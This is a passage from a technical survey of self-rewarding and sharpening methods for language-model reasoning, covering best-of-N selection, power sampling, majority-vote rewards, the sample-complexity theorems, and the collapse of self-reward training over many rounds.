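Nothing in the training procedure shows whether q is above the break-even share, and on hard questions it may not be. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, a majority vote over 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on most of the hard science problems tested. Voting only when a few samples already agreed, or when the model's next-token probabilities showed little uncertainty, did not solve this, because neither signal identified the problems where voting helps.

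*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same dependence for models trained by reinforcement learning on self-rewards. Within a problem, training amplified the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. Training that strengthened an error on one problem could still correct the answer to another, which fits Wilson and colleagues' account of how shared parameters carry improvements between questions. The example above doesn't include this benefit, since each question there keeps its own top answer.

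### Likelihood against majority

The result also depends on which self-reward is used to rank the responses. Suppose a model reaches answer A by one line of reasoning with probability 0.2, and answer B by four lines of reasoning with probability 0.15 each. The remaining 0.2 is spread over many other responses. The most likely response ends in A, but B has a total probability of 0.6, so a majority vote over many samples returns B.

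Raising the probability of each whole response to a power shifts probability gradually from B to A as the power increases. At a power of 4, the four paths to B together are still slightly more probable than the single path to A. Above a power of about 4.8, A is more probable. Moderate and strong sharpening can therefore favour different answers, even with the same base model and self-reward.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, argue that for reasoning problems it is the answer that should be sharpened. They add up the probabilities of all reasoning paths that lead to an answer, then raise the total to a power. If the power is a whole number K, the result is the probability that K independent samples all give that answer. With K = 4, B becomes 81 times as likely as A, and as K grows the method turns into majority voting. On mathematics and coding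 tests it beat sharpening of whole responses and ran up to 38 times as fast. On mathematics it came close to majority voting but did not beat it. Its advantage is greater for code, where two correct programs rarely match word for word, so an exact vote doesn't count them as agreeing.

Combining the two self-rewards can be worse than using either one. Suppose three paths to the correct answer have probabilities of 0.12 each, one path to a wrong answer has 0.24, and 40 other responses with different wrong answers have 0.01 each. The correct answer has the highest total probability, 0.36. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises that total to 0.41, so a single sample is more likely to be right than before. But the main wrong answer rises from 0.24 to 0.55, so a majority vote over the sharpened samples returns it.

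Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this on real tests. They compared votes over eight ordinary samples with votes over eight samples from a model sharpened to the fourth power. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They also note that the same power has very different effects on different prompts. For powers close to 1, the change in the distribution is proportional to the variance of the responses' log-probabilities, which differs from prompt to prompt. Their fix scores each response by its rank among responses to the same prompt and limits how much the highest-ranked ones can gain.

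Log-probability is also biased toward short responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a response a probability of 0.11, while a hundred tokens at 0.95 each give one a probability of 0.006. The longer response scores lower even though the model is more certain of each token. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the order. Other measures of certainty may also do slightly better than log-probability. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared choosing the response with the highest log-probability to choosing by the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Choosing by entropy did modestly better in all twelve comparisons.

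### The experiments of 2024

Huang and colleagues first tested whether a high log-probability goes with a correct answer. They used seven general models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They tested these on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA) and the college biology, physics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. An eighth model, tuned for the game, played the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. For each question, they drew 50 responses and kept the one with the highest log-probability.

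Best-of-50 beat a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, and on at least one task for every model, but not in every combination. Most of the gain usually came within the first 10 or 20 samples. In the combinations whose scores were plotted, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

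Accuracy sometimes fell as N grew. One cause was a weak base model, such as Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, whose log-probabilities predicted correctness poorly. The other was the bias toward short responses. On GSM8K, the most likely responses from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were short, skipped the reasoning, and were more often wrong.

A score that is higher on average for correct responses can still mislead at large N, because the selected response comes from further up the range of scores as N grows. If a wrong response has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample and outscores everything else, it is selected 1% of the time with one sample, about 40% with 50 and 87% with 200. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) develops this into a general theory. Whether more samples help depends on whether correct or incorrect responses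 dominate among the highest scores, and that group may not have the higher average score.

Huang and colleagues also tried length-normalised log-probability and majority voting as self-rewards, and both generally gave larger improvements than plain log-probability. Nearly every model produced a correct answer at least once in 50 attempts on most questions, which suggests that a better way of selecting responses could bring much larger gains. On the true-or-false and multiple-choice tasks, however, this result is weak evidence of hidden ability, because 50 random guesses would almost always include the right answer.

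They then trained models on the winning responses, using the first algorithm with N = 50. The accuracy gains below are percentages of the base model's accuracy with greedy decoding, so a gain of 19.2% would take a model from 50% to 59.6%.

| Model and task | Relative gain in accuracy | Increase in average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.2% | 48.3 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.5% | 5.6 |
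| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.9% | 5.7 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, GSM8K | 1.8% | 1.5 |

The trained models answered with a single ordinary sample, so training had captured at least part of the benefit of drawing 50 samples. In the Phi3.5-Mini runs, drawing 50 responses and selecting one at the time of use still worked better, so training had not captured all of the benefit. Mistral-7B got worse at first, and recovering took about 90% of its training.

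Selection had already worked well for these four combinations, and each figure is from the best point in training, averaged over three runs. The results show that a model can learn to sharpen itself, but they are weak evidence of how often this would help on a task chosen in advance. The increase in log-probability also predicted the gain in accuracy poorly. Phi3.5-Mini on ProntoQA and Mistral-7B on MATH had almost the same increase, but Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy improved more, and far more consistently across runs.

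### Sampling from the powered distribution

Karan and Du tried to sample directly from the base distribution raised to a power α, without training. At their best setting, α = 4, this distribution is the exact solution of the reinforcement-learning objective with β = 1/3.

Their sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only the ratios of its probabilities are available. It writes the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding a block, it picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there on. It always accepts the new version if

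(p(new)/p(old))^α × q(old)/q(new)

is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to that number. Here p is the base model's probability and q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce each version. The sampler repeats this ten times per block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trained the same models on mathematics problems with an answer key. HumanEval is a test of short programming tasks. The figures are percentages of problems solved with one response.

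| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

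For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, without using any correct answers. The Phi result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GRPO barely helped that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming. Lowering the temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary sampling. Power sampling scored between 3 and 8 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH500.

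Later work casts doubt on the explanation. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that existing samplers don't reach the powered distribution with realistic amounts of computation. One of these samplers, *Power-SMC* (2026), extends many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly duplicates the ones with the most weight. In a run with 64 partial responses, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the set was worth only about eight equally weighted responses, and the final set descended from six distinct beginnings. A simple form of best-of-N, which periodically keeps the most likely partial responses and copies them, reproduced most of the gains. The samplers seem to work mainly by searching for likely responses.

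Talwar and colleagues then trained models toward the powered distribution, using reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward. This is a different implementation of Huang and colleagues' second algorithm. The trained models came much closer to the target distribution, the theoretical optimum, than the samplers did, but their answers were not reliably better. Accuracy rose above that of low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably well suited to the task, and the gains were noisy.

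The benefit also shrinks on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to three base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On MATH500, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than sampling at a moderately low temperature, a gain 18% to 27% as large as that from reinforcement learning with an answer key. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, it produced no consistent gain.

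With ordinary sampling, Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models tested, solved 408 MATH500 problems at least once in eight attempts. With power sampling it solved 400, only two of which ordinary sampling had missed. Sharpening had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A repeated sentence is easy to predict, so a search for likely text can get stuck repeating it.

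Zhang and colleagues also identified part of what sharpening missed. They had the base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used the top token from the model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Accuracy reached only 14.7% when they kept the RL model's opening word but used the base model's top token wherever the two later differed.

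## How much sampling sharpening needs

Best-of-N can select only a response it has drawn, so the number of draws it needs depends on how often the base model produces its own top response. If that response has probability p, N draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.1, 50 draws miss it 0.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues show that ln(1/ρ)/p draws are always enough to keep the chance of a miss at or below ρ.

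The top response is drawn much less often when it is long. Suppose each of its tokens has a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. A response of 100 such tokens appears once in about 38,000 draws, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 113,000 draws. A response of 200 such tokens appears once in about 1.4 billion draws.

### What the theorems count

A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the top response for all but a share ε of prompts. A δ just under one half is enough in practice, because greedy decoding finds the top response once its probability is above one half. The threshold can't be lower, because if the top response has a probability of 0.49 and all the others share a different first token, greedy decoding picks that token and misses the top response.

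Huang and colleagues measure how much sampling sharpening needs in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework, which assumes that the learner has no access to the base model's internals. The learner draws n prompts at random, draws N responses to each, and receives the probability of each response. They count the total number of responses, m = nN. Any algorithm of this kind takes at least as long to run as it takes to draw these responses.

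The cost depends mainly on the coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the top response:

C = E[1/π_base(y\*(x) | x)].

Here y\*(x) is the base model's most likely response to prompt x. For a single prompt, C is the average number of draws needed to get that response. For a set of prompts, C is the mean of these numbers, so a few difficult prompts can dominate it. If the top response has a probability of 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 0.00003 on the rest, C is about 335, although 99% of the prompts need only two draws on average.

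### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues is a lower bound. For some class Π of possible base models, every sample-and-evaluate algorithm needs at least about

C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

responses to put more than half the probability on the top response for all but a share ε of prompts. Here |Π| is the number of models in the class, and its logarithm measures how much the learner has to find out.

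The proof uses a set of prompts in which one trivial prompt comes up most of the time, and every model in the class answers it the same way. The remaining probability is spread over d hard prompts. On each of these, one hidden response out of M is about twice as likely as any of the others, which are almost equally likely. Until the learner draws the hidden response, it can only rule out the responses it has already seen. Finding it for one prompt gives no information about the hidden responses to the other prompts.

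Suppose 50 hard prompts together make up 16% of all prompts, and each has 1,000 responses. The hidden response has a probability of 0.002, and C is about 81. If an algorithm draws 156,000 responses in total, about 500 are for each hard prompt, and it still misses the hidden response 37% of the time. It therefore fails on about 6% of all prompts.

The bound contains 1/ε twice because the hard prompts are rare. Their total probability needs to be only somewhat above ε, so about a fraction ε of draws land on them and the rest go to the trivial prompt. Each hard prompt can also have about C/ε responses without pushing the average above C. Finding d hidden responses then takes about d · C/ε useful draws, or d · C/ε² in total. The rest of the formula is d written in terms of |Π|. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses a similar construction for a later lower bound on a single round.

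This is a worst case. On real tasks, prompts resemble one another, so a model that has learned the top response to one may do better on others.

### Why best-of-N training matches the bound

Fine-tuning on best-of-N responses comes close to this limit. Theorem 4.1 of Huang and colleagues sets N = N\* · ln(2/δ), where N\* is a number we can choose. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the share of prompts on which the trained model falls short of 1 − δ is then at most a constant times

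log(|Π|/ρ)/(δn) + C/N\*,

where Π is now the class of models that training can produce.

The second term covers prompts whose top response is too rare to find, meaning that 1/p exceeds N\*. Since 1/p averages C, this happens on at most a fraction C/N\* of prompts. On the rest, N draws miss the top response with probability at most δ/2, which gives rise to the factor ln(2/δ).

The first term covers errors in training. With n prompts, the average squared Hellinger distance between the trained model and the best-of-N distribution is at most 2·log(|Π|/ρ)/n. On a prompt where best-of-N gives the top response probability at least 1 − δ/2 and the trained model gives it less than 1 − δ, the squared distance is at least about δ/12. Dividing the bound on the average by δ/12 therefore limits the fraction of such prompts.

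Making both terms about ε takes n of order log|Π|/(δε) and N\* of order C/ε. The total cost is

m = O(C · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δε²)).

For a fixed δ, this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the factor 1/δ is necessary, but the factor matters little if δ only has to be below one half.

These formulas are more useful for seeing how the required amount of sampling grows than for choosing how much to sample. A network with a million 16-bit weights has a log|Π| of about 11 million. For that network, with δ = 0.4 and a training error on 2.5% of prompts, the constants in the proof would require more than 20 billion prompts.

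### Deciding when to stop drawing

With a fixed N, most draws on easy prompts are unnecessary. Huang and colleagues therefore analyse a version whose number of draws varies by prompt. The algorithm stops once the number of draws reaches ln(2/δ)/p̂, where p̂ is the highest probability among the responses drawn so far.

With δ = 0.4, ln(2/δ) is 1.61. If the first response has a probability of 0.05, the planned number of draws is 33. If the fifth draw then produces a response with a probability of 0.2, that number falls to nine.

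The algorithm always makes at least ln(2/δ)/p draws, because p̂ cannot exceed the top response's probability p. It therefore misses the top response with probability at most δ/2. It can stop once it has found the top response and made this minimum number of draws, so it rarely continues for long after that. On average, it makes at most (1 + ln(2/δ))/p draws per prompt.

Averaged over prompts, the adaptive rule makes at most (1 + ln(2/δ)) · C draws, with no factor of 1/ε. The total number of draws therefore grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and a second lower bound shows that adaptive algorithms can't improve on this. With C = 10 and δ = 0.4, the adaptive rule averages at most about 26 draws per prompt. By Theorem 4.1, a fixed N of 644 draws per prompt limits the share of missed prompts to 2.5%.

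*Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson, 2026) gives a similar stopping rule for probabilistic models in general and proves that no valid rule based only on independent draws can stop substantially sooner. It also distinguishes finding the most likely outcome from confirming that it is the most likely. If all outcomes are equally likely, the first draw is already a top outcome, but confirming this takes about as many draws as there are outcomes.

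Their rule adds a shortcut for the opposite case. Suppose the first two draws have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20. The unseen outcomes have a total probability of 0.35, so none of them can beat 0.45, and the search can stop with certainty that it has found the most likely outcome. The method of Shorvon and colleagues also needs fewer draws when outcomes similar to the top one have similar probabilities and a near-best outcome is acceptable.

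### Accepting near-best responses

Much of the sampling needed for long responses comes from requiring one exact wording. Huang and colleagues also prove their results for a relaxed target, which accepts any response whose probability is within a chosen fraction of the maximum. The coverage coefficient then uses the total probability of these responses.

If the 100-token response with a probability of 0.00003 has 1,000 rewordings that are each at least 90% as likely, their combined probability is at least 0.024, so one of them appears about once in 42 draws or more often. Relaxing the target to accept near-best responses therefore makes a small coverage coefficient much more plausible for ordinary text. However, a near-best response can differ from the top one in a digit as easily as in a synonym, so the accepted set may contain both right and wrong answers.

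### Whether the model can represent the target

Theorem 4.1 assumes realizability, meaning that the class of models being trained contains the distribution of best-of-N responses. Huang and colleagues show, using two-token responses, that a model class can contain the base model but not a sharpened version of it.

In their example, the base model starts with token 1 or token 2, each with a probability of nearly one half. After token 1, all n possible second tokens are equally likely. After token 2, the second token is almost certainly 1. The most likely response is therefore "2, 1", with a probability of nearly one half. But the model's features for the first token are identical for 1 and 2, so every model in the class gives the two the same probability, and none can raise "2, 1" above one half, however large its weights.

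Best-of-N selection at the time of use doesn't have this problem, because it involves no training. Training also replaces only the parallel work of drawing many responses. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from reasoning that a model has to write out step by step, which other work suggests training cannot replace.

### Reinforcement learning needs a margin

The pairwise form of the reinforcement-learning algorithm draws only two responses per prompt, but it needs stronger assumptions. The model class must contain the algorithm's target, which is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β. The top response must also be at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other, for some margin γ above zero.

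The smaller the margin, the more precise training has to be. In the earlier near-tie, where the two responses had probabilities of 0.36 and 0.35, the log-probabilities differ by only 0.028. To keep the runner-up's probability below 40% on at least 95% of such prompts, training has to bring the average log-probability within about 0.0006 of its maximum.

Theorem 4.2 also requires a limit, C_conc, on the concentrability of every model in the class. The concentrability of a model π is the average of π(y | x)/π_base(y | x) over responses drawn from π. If π always gives one response that has a probability of 0.001 under the base model, this average is 1,000. Training uses only responses drawn from the base model, so without this limit, it could choose a model that does badly on responses missing from the data.

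The resulting cost is, up to smaller logarithmic factors,

m = C_conc · log³(C_loss · |Π|/ρ) / (γ²δ²ε²).

C_loss is at least the number of possible responses, and the formula cubes its logarithm. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that logarithm is at least 1,082. A margin of 3% also requires over 1,000 times as much sampling as a margin of 100%. Huang and colleagues consider the size of C_loss a mild problem because only its logarithm matters. They suspect that the guarantee is pessimistic and that a more cautious training objective could remove the need for C_conc.

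### Exploration in place of coverage

In Theorem 4.3, Huang and colleagues remove the bound's dependence on coverage by letting the learner explore. Their algorithm is a variant of XPO, an existing method for exploratory training. In each round it draws one response from the current model and one from the base model, adds both to its data, and fits a new model. A bonus in the training objective favours models that move probability away from the base model's usual responses.

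In the bound, a quantity called the sequential extrapolation coefficient replaces coverage. It is small if a few comparisons determine the rest, and large if models in the class can keep fitting all the comparisons seen so far and still be badly wrong on the next one. The margin condition remains, and the learner must now be able to query the base model's probabilities for responses that model did not draw.

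The clearest example is the linear softmax model, where

π(y | x) ∝ exp(⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩).

Each response has a known list of d features, φ(x, y), and the d weights in θ determine its score. Raising such a model to a power just multiplies θ by a constant. For this class, the extrapolation coefficient grows roughly in proportion to d. Theorem 4.4 gives a number of samples that is polynomial in d, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/γ, the size of the weights and the logarithm of the number of responses, and does not depend on C.

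The difference can be enormous. Suppose a prompt has a trillion possible responses, each a point on the unit sphere in 25 dimensions, with all points at least 1/4 apart. (The sphere has room for more than a trillion such points.) Each point's coordinates are the response's features, and θ equals the top response's point. The top response is then at least 3% more likely than any other but at most 7.4 times as likely, so best-of-N needs more than 100 billion draws on average to find it. But log-probabilities are linear in the features, so the probabilities of 26 suitable responses are enough to solve for θ, even if the top response is not among them.

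Huang and colleagues call this result stylised. Anyone who knows θ can write down the sharpened model immediately, so the problem is interesting only because the learner in their framework cannot see θ. Real language models also have no short, known list of features in which the log-probability of a whole response is exactly linear. Huang and colleagues expect that, in the worst case, coverage remains necessary even for learners that can ask about any response.

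An algorithm that makes few queries can also take a long time to run. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied linear softmax models with a reward from an outside source. In this setting, exploration can make the number of reward queries independent of coverage. But in the worst case, an algorithm must either query the reward of a large share of all responses or draw a number of samples that grows with coverage, up to a limit set by β and d. This result does not contradict Theorem 4.4, because drawing a response in their setting doesn't reveal its log-probability. Nobody knows whether XPO's training objective can be solved in polynomial time.

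Foster and colleagues also found that a method that explores only with softmax models from the class, and outputs one of them, cannot both use few reward queries and run fast, even when coverage is good. Exploring only during training may therefore be a mistake. Their algorithm avoids this limit by drawing extra responses from the base model whenever it is used and accepting each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Under a further assumption about what token-by-token models can represent, exploring one token at a time helps much more. With a probability of 0.9 per token, the relevant coefficient could be about 1.1 instead of 38,000.

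Changes to next-token probabilities that take little compute cannot replace this work. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives the exact gap between lowering the temperature and raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power. The gap depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over the continuations of each token. In the earlier example with "ab", "ba" and "bb", the odds of starting with "a" are twice as high after squaring whole-response probabilities as after squaring next-token probabilities, because "b" has two equally likely continuations and "a" has one.

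### The target is the model's own answer

The guarantees in these theorems don't depend on whether the model's responses are correct. If a base model assigns probability 0.1 to its top response for every prompt, its coverage coefficient is 10, whether those responses are all right or all wrong. If they are all wrong, successful sharpening makes the model reliably wrong.

In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), coverage instead means the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses. The paper shows that next-token training tends to produce this coverage, which best-of-N needs when some score can identify the good responses. A model can have high coverage and still give more probability to a wrong answer. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) proves a guarantee for one round of self-improvement with a general reward. The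 guarantee gets stronger with more questions and more answers per question.

Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in accuracy depends on the covariance between true reward and self-reward under the powered distribution, meaning how far correct responses tend to have higher log-probabilities. This covariance can change sign as the power increases. Suppose the top answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.40, the correct answer has 0.35, and 25 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities raises accuracy from 35% to 43%, because it mostly removes the minor errors. A power of 10 reduces accuracy to 21%, and full sharpening reduces it to zero.

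A theorem that guarantees nearly complete sharpening can therefore guarantee too much sharpening. Talwar and colleagues found a related pattern in how often at least one of several responses was correct. This rate generally fell as the power increased, but a mild power of 1.5 improved it.

Sharpening is also limited to what the base model can produce. The exact solution of the regularised objective raises the base model's probabilities to a power, so a response with zero probability keeps zero probability. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but sharpening makes unlikely responses even less likely. At a power of 4, a response a thousandth as likely as the top one becomes a trillionth as likely. A network trained on finite data can depart from the exact solution and produce something new, but the objective doesn't reward it for doing so. Exploration doesn't remove the limit either,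 because the reward is still the base model's log-probability, which is minus infinity for a zero-probability response.

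## Repeated self-rewarding: convergence to the model's own answer, and collapse

In the sharpening theorems, the base model's scores for the responses stay fixed throughout training. Many practical methods instead train in rounds and recompute the scores from the newest model each time, so a response that gains probability in one round earns a higher reward in the next.

### How the rounds compound

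Suppose each round rewards a response with its log-probability under the current model π_t, and the KL penalty keeps the next model close to π_t. With unlimited data, the earlier solution for a single round gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β).

T rounds therefore raise the base model's probabilities to the power (1 + 1/β)ᵀ. With β = 1, the power doubles every round. If the base model gives three responses probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the top response's probability rises to 47%, 61%, 83% and 98% over four rounds. If the base model kept scoring the responses while the penalty were measured against the newest model, the power after four rounds would be 5 instead of 16, and the top response's probability would reach 68%.

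A distribution is a fixed point of this update only if all the responses it can produce are equally likely. Ties between responses are unstable, because each round multiplies any difference in log-probability by 1 + 1/β. A model that always gives the same response is a stable fixed point, whatever that response is. If the base model has a single most likely response, the loop converges to it.

A single round with a small penalty, β = 1/15, also raises the probabilities to the power 16. So with unlimited data, repetition achieves nothing that one round with a smaller penalty could not, and any advantage must come from how it uses finite samples.

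### Testing the convergence theorem

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses this loop when each round uses n prompts with two sampled responses each. Its central quantity is the policy condition number,

κ_t = E[1/π_t(y_t\*(x) | x)],

where y_t\*(x) is the most likely response to prompt x under the model of round t. At the start, κ₀ is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 for a model that gives one fixed response to each prompt.

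Theorem 4.1 is a lower bound for a single round. It defines failure on a prompt as a new model giving at most half its probability to its own top response. For some class Π of models, the share of failures after n samples is, up to logarithmic factors, at least about

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n).

Taken literally, this can't hold for every algorithm, because one could ignore the data and output a model that always answers "yes", which gives its own top response a probability of 1 on every prompt. The proof in the appendix uses a different event, in which the new model gives at most half its probability to the base model's top response. For that event, the formula agrees with the lower bound of Huang and colleagues, solved for the error instead of the number of samples.

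The main result, Theorem 5.3, covers T rounds. It assumes realizability and a penalty β of order 1/√n or smaller. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of at most 1 − δ is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its own top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows. The paper concludes that repeated rounds overcome even a base model so poor that a single round would almost certainly fail.

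The definition of c includes round zero, which undermines this conclusion. The base model's top response must have a probability of at least c on every prompt, so κ₀ is at most 1/c. The expression in square brackets is therefore at most 2/√c after one round and approaches 1/√c after many, so repetition improves the stated bound by a factor of two at most, and often by much less. If κ₀ is 10 but the top response to one rare prompt has a probability of 0.001, the expression falls from 34.8 to 31.6. According to a corollary, the number of rounds needed to suppress the base model's influence is about log(cκ₀)/log(1 + √(nc)), which is zero or negative because cκ₀ can't exceed 1.

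The appendix gives a better bound for one round, proportional to √κ₀ with no 1/√c term. In the same example, √κ₀ is 3.2, so the guarantee after one round is roughly ten times as strong as the guarantee after infinitely many. The appendix also derives a recurrence for κ_t and shows that it contracts toward a limit. But that limit is above 1/c, and κ_t is already below 1/c in every round by the definition of c.

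An intermediate step in the proof supports a more modest benefit. Let A be the one-round failure bound without its factor 1/δ. Before rounding up, the appendix has

κ₁ ≤ 1 + A/c + A · ln((1 − c)(1 − A)/(Ac)).

Suppose the top response to every prompt starts with a probability of 0.01, so that κ₀ = 100, and that c = 0.01 and A = 0.01. Then κ₁ is at most 2.1, and the failure bound for the next round is about seven times lower. This improvement requires A to be small, which means one round must already succeed on most prompts. The inequality therefore supports using more rounds to refine a model that already works reasonably well, but it doesn't show that more rounds can fix a very poor one.

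Theorem 5.3 also measures success by the final model's own top response. With finite samples, an error in one round can change the top response, and later rounds reinforce the new one. The theorem still counts this as a success if the final model is confident. A model that gives the same answer to every prompt with certainty meets this standard perfectly and has the best possible condition number.

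### Fitting a limit to the training curve

In practice, training often levels off before the model becomes certain. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with two equations. In the paper's procedure, the model generates several responses to each question, scores them, and discards those with low scores. It then trains on the remaining response with the highest log-probability per token.

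They compare two uncertainties. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary response, and the verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same average for the selected responses. Let G = U_s − U_v be the gap between them. They assume that both fall at rates that depend on how far the gap exceeds some final value G∞:

dU_s/dt = −a(G − G∞) and dU_v/dt = −b(G − G∞), with a > b.

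Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the excess gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−(a−b)t). The solver's uncertainty therefore approaches

U_s(0) − (a/(a − b)) · (G(0) − G∞).

Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 50 and the verifier's at 40, the final gap is 2, and a is twice b. The solver's uncertainty then falls by 16, to 34, and the verifier's by 8, to 32. Progress stops when the selected response is no longer sufficiently better than an ordinary one.

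Sun and colleagues chose these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics and did not derive them from the training algorithm. Oddly, the equations imply that the solver would have finished more confident if it had started less confident. If it had started at 51, with everything else unchanged, it would have ended at 33.

Over ten epochs of training Phi-4-mini on MATH and GSM8K, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the uncertainties. This is fairly weak evidence for the mechanism, because an exponential curve can fit almost any smooth decline that levels off. Sun and colleagues also compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model from successive stages of training. The fitted rate for the solver was 146.3 in the earliest version and 16.0 in the version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which suggests that earlier training had used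 up much of the available improvement.

Accuracy improved as well. Phi-4-mini rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, and Llama-3.2-3B rose from 36.0% to 49.2% and from 63.1% to 88.7%, respectively. These figures are for the questions used in training, but the models never saw the correct answers. However, the fitted limit is on uncertainty, so the same curve could describe a model that grows more certain of its wrong answers.

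### A majority vote as a moving reward

For questions with short final answers, the most common self-reward is TTRL's majority vote, worth either 1 or 0. Suppose the majority answer has a total probability of p. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every response with that answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales, so the new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

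Each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting probability of p = 0.3, the answer's probability rises to 54%, 76% and 90% over the first three rounds and passes 98% in the fifth.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves that, under this update, the model converges geometrically to its initial majority answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In the limit, responses with other answers have zero probability, while responses with the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities.

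The proof requires the majority answer to stay the same in every round, which is less certain with few votes. If the model favours one of two answers by 55% to 45%, a vote among three samples returns the less likely answer 43% of the time, and training on that vote could reverse the model's preference. The proof also requires every update to cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy, but the theorem as stated assumes only that p keeps rising, and a rising sequence can level off below 1. The probability of other answers shrinks by the stated factor of e^(−1/β) per round only if each update reaches its optimum.

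To check these assumptions, the study trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 votes per step. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to above 98% on all four problems after 50 steps. The study's ordinary training runs used eight votes, so this test shows what happens when voting noise is very small.

### Early gains and later collapse

Majority-vote training has produced some large gains, such as TTRL's nearly 19 points on MATH-500. On many mathematics questions, agreement seems to correlate with correctness strongly enough to make the reward useful. In its main experiments, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trains Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, the majority reward matched or beat training with correct answers on three competition tests.

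After that, the majority reward kept rising, while the test scores and the reward's agreement with the correct answers both fell. Tuning four training settings for each of five self-rewards mostly changed when this happened. The most stable combination delayed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

The self-rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, and rewarding low entropy per token made them repetitive. Training deteriorated more slowly with majority voting and with a reward for distributions far from uniform. In theory, each reward would lead to the same kind of sharpened model in the limit, but training reinforces whatever raises the particular score.

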